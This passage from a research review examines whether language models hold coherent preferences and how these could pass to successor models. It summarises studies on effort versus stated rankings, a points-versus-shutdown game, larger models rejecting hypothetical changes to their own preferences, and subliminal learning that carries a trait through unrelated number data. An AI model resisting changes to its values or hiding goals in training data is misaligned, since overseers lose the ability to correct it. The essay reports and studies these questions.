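*Mind the Gap* (2026) contrasts the results of *Utility Engineering* with evidence that what models say they prefer often differs from what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the connection between preferences and behavior directly. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven newer models. The functions predicted about 94% of further choices, so the models were very coherent by this measure.

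They then asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

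The models could do better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged the models to make an effort. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect, as the models did worse work when it was something clearly harmful. But the models' own rankings made no measurable difference. A ranking that predicts nearly every answer to a questionnaire may therefore have no effect on how hard the model works for the things it ranks highest.

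*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) describes a game that raises a similar doubt. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but picking 3 also brings some degree of shutdown, deletion, human oversight or another drawback. In another version, picking 2 earns free time. Someone who wanted both to earn points and to avoid shutdown would pick 3 when the threat was mild and stop once it became severe.

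At most five of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a clear pattern of this kind, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. But the models were told to maximise their points. A model that always picked 3 may just have been following instructions, and its choices would be coherent. The result is better evidence that models lack stable preferences about their own treatment than that their preferences are incoherent in general.

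Medical decisions provide a more realistic test. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients. The models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and they separately estimated the probability of illness. The team used these answers to infer how bad each model seemed to consider each kind of mistake. For example, if missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm and deferring isn't possible, a model should diagnose the illness whenever it estimates the probability to be above 10%.

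The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. When the models were asked what costs they were using, their answers matched only 24% to 60%. So an AI like these that builds a successor might be unable to tell it what goal to pursue, even if the AI's own decisions follow a goal fairly well.

Adding the probability of illness to the prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%, but it also made the models act as if deferring was worse than before. Each prompt therefore brought out a fairly consistent set of preferences, but the set differed between prompts, as we would expect if the models' values were malleable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for choices about money. Models' choices there are highly transitive, but this doesn't guarantee that the models ignore economically irrelevant details.

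### Does behaviour become more coherent?

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey on whether more intelligent things behave more coherently. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fits a single consistent goal. The entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

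The raters put a single ant at the coherent end of the scale and humans at the incoherent end. Critics replied that the raters had probably judged how simple an ant's behaviour is, rather than how coherent. An ant might keep up its routine where it no longer helped the colony, whereas a person who wanted to feed a queen would find another way. The survey may therefore show only that intelligent things have more complicated goals, which is compatible with having one utility function.

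Sohl-Dickstein later helped to measure the behaviour of AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They ran each model about 30 times on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The team defines a model's "error-incoherence" as the share of its error that comes from variance.

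For example, if a model's code passes a programming test in a fraction p of its runs, its error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p).

| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The model in the last row is by far the most reliable and also has the highest error-incoherence. A high score means that the model's failures are inconsistent, not that it often behaves inconsistently.

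The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The quirk in the table doesn't explain this result, because the models were less accurate on the science questions that took longer.

The pattern also held within a single task, when the team compared a model's longer attempts at each question with its shorter ones. Both were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts. This is possible because a model that always passes one test and always fails another has the same error as one that passes each half the time, but only the second is inconsistent.

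The failures of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty.

In a simpler experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

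Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That seems plausible for models like the ones they tested, but it assumes that nothing corrects the errors. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A system that can draft a plan many times before acting could reduce its variance in the same way, although it couldn't redo an irreversible action, such as clearing a forest.

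Most of these tests also have correct answers set by people. A model that gives five different answers to a chemistry question may not know the chemistry, and its answers are weak evidence of what it wants. The study is much better evidence about whether a system can carry out a long plan than about whether its preferences form a single ranking.

### What happens when systems improve themselves?

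Some AI systems can already change parts of themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a programming agent rewrite its own code, tested the new versions, and kept a growing collection of them to build on. The agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agent kept the same underlying language model, and people chose the test. It acquired better tools and working methods, but the experiment didn't measure whether its preferences became more consistent.

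Other methods make a model's answers more consistent with each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can make a model more accurate without anyone telling it the right answers. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model gives the whole set. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 60% chance on one question and, after answering "yes", gives "no" a 90% chance on a related question. The pair "yes, no" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while "yes, yes" has a probability of 0.06.

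There are too many combinations of answers to check them all, so the method changes one answer at a time. It picks a question, has the model answer it again with all its other answers in view, and repeats. Answers that don't fit the rest tend to be replaced. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of consistency is the best guide when there are few correct answers to learn from.

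They compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. It also resembles Ngo's value systematization. But "coherence" here means that a model's answers predict each other, so a model with cyclic preferences could still be coherent in this sense. If it had learned that people with its character prefer hospitals to forest, forest to telescopes, and telescopes to hospitals, each answer would help predict the others.

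If the method did remove the cycle, the result would depend on which ranking the model found most probable, and therefore on its original training. The truth can lead different models to the same answers on factual questions, but it's much less clear that anything would lead them to the same preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare various outcomes with futures in which the model's own ranking of two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more inclined to reject reversals of their stronger preferences. This is consistent with an agent that judges the future by its present standards, and such an agent would have a reason not to repair a cycle in its preferences. But the questions were hypothetical, and the team doesn't claim that models resist actual changes.

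The same team also tested whether a long stretch of work would shift a model's preferences. They placed the preference questions after longer and longer records of software problems, and the model's utilities hardly changed. That suggests some stability over one long task, but the software problems had little to do with the subjects of the questions, such as parrots or property rights. A system that kept notes about its own decisions for months might change much more.

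### What passes from one model to another?

Leading AI companies now use AI to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. Models also write training data for other models and score their answers. These projects show how preferences can pass from one model to another, but people still set the aims, so we can't tell from them what successor a model would build if it could choose.

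A model can pass a preference to another model through training data that doesn't mention it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had started from different networks.

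This gives a builder an easier way to pass on its goals than Salib's argument might suggest, but only if the successor starts from the same network. The builder might also pass on goals without intending to, along with quirks it would rather remove. The starting network therefore matters a lot, and nobody could see that by reading the training data.

*Utility Engineering* describes an experiment that deliberately used one model to shape another's preferences. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate American citizens, with details such as age and occupation drawn from census data. Six simulated citizens voted on each pair of outcomes. The team then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the split in the votes, so that if four of the six preferred an outcome, the model would choose it two thirds of the time. After training on about 10,000 questions, the smaller model showed less political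 bias, including in cases outside its training.

The designers chose to split the citizens evenly between Democrats and Republicans at random, regardless of their other details. They also told the model not to assume far-left views when it played a Democrat or moderate views when it played a Republican. Wording those two instructions differently might have given the smaller model different political preferences, but the team doesn't report how much difference this would make.

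Language models also specify goals for ordinary programs. A traveller might describe what they like, and a language model estimates how much they would pay for various flights so that a program can find the best one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether one utility function could explain such estimates. Suppose a model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If both flights have the same price, the second would need a $100 discount to be equally attractive, but the model might estimate $40 when asked directly for the discount.

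The team tested six models on examples with flights, flats and hotels, and found large inconsistencies in their estimates of a user's preferences, even after averaging many answers. These results don't measure the models' own preferences, but they show how an incoherent system can produce a coherent successor with an arbitrary goal. The program that picks the flight follows one utility function exactly, but that function depends on which kind of question the programmer asked the model.

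### Which theoretical claims do these results bear on?

More capable models usually have fewer preference cycles, which gives some support to Taylor's claim that coherence takes intelligence. Their developers trained them on more text and rewarded better answers, so this is closer to Grace's second route, in which a system becomes coherent through its makers or its training. The results don't show that money pumps made the models more coherent, since the models didn't lose resources through their cycles and then decide to change.

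Grace's step from weak goals to strong ones looks less secure, because the models in Zhou and Ackerman's study ranked outcomes very clearly but didn't work harder for the ones they ranked highest. Models with more freedom to act, or models trained on much longer projects, might behave differently. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

There is also evidence that systems from different developers become more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models liked and disliked many of the same kinds of question. The models learned from much of the same text, which Mazeika and colleagues consider a likely cause, so these findings may not show that capable builders would make similar successors. To separate the effect of capability from that of shared text, researchers would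 need capable models with very different training.

These experiments did not test the central predictions about self-modification and successors. No model had all three of a known preference cycle, a way to change its own preferences, and the freedom to decide whether to change them. No model decided for itself whether to build a successor with a fixed goal, or negotiated with another model over the goal of a joint successor.

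Researchers could test some of this on a small scale. They could train a hundred copies of a model to have the same cycle of preferences among hospitals, forest and telescopes, with slight differences in the order of the training data, and give each copy control of some simulated land. Each copy could then keep its preferences, edit them, or write the training data for a successor. If most copies kept the cycle, the case for self-repair would look weaker. If they built successors that ranked the three options in different ways, small differences in training would have determined how the land was used.
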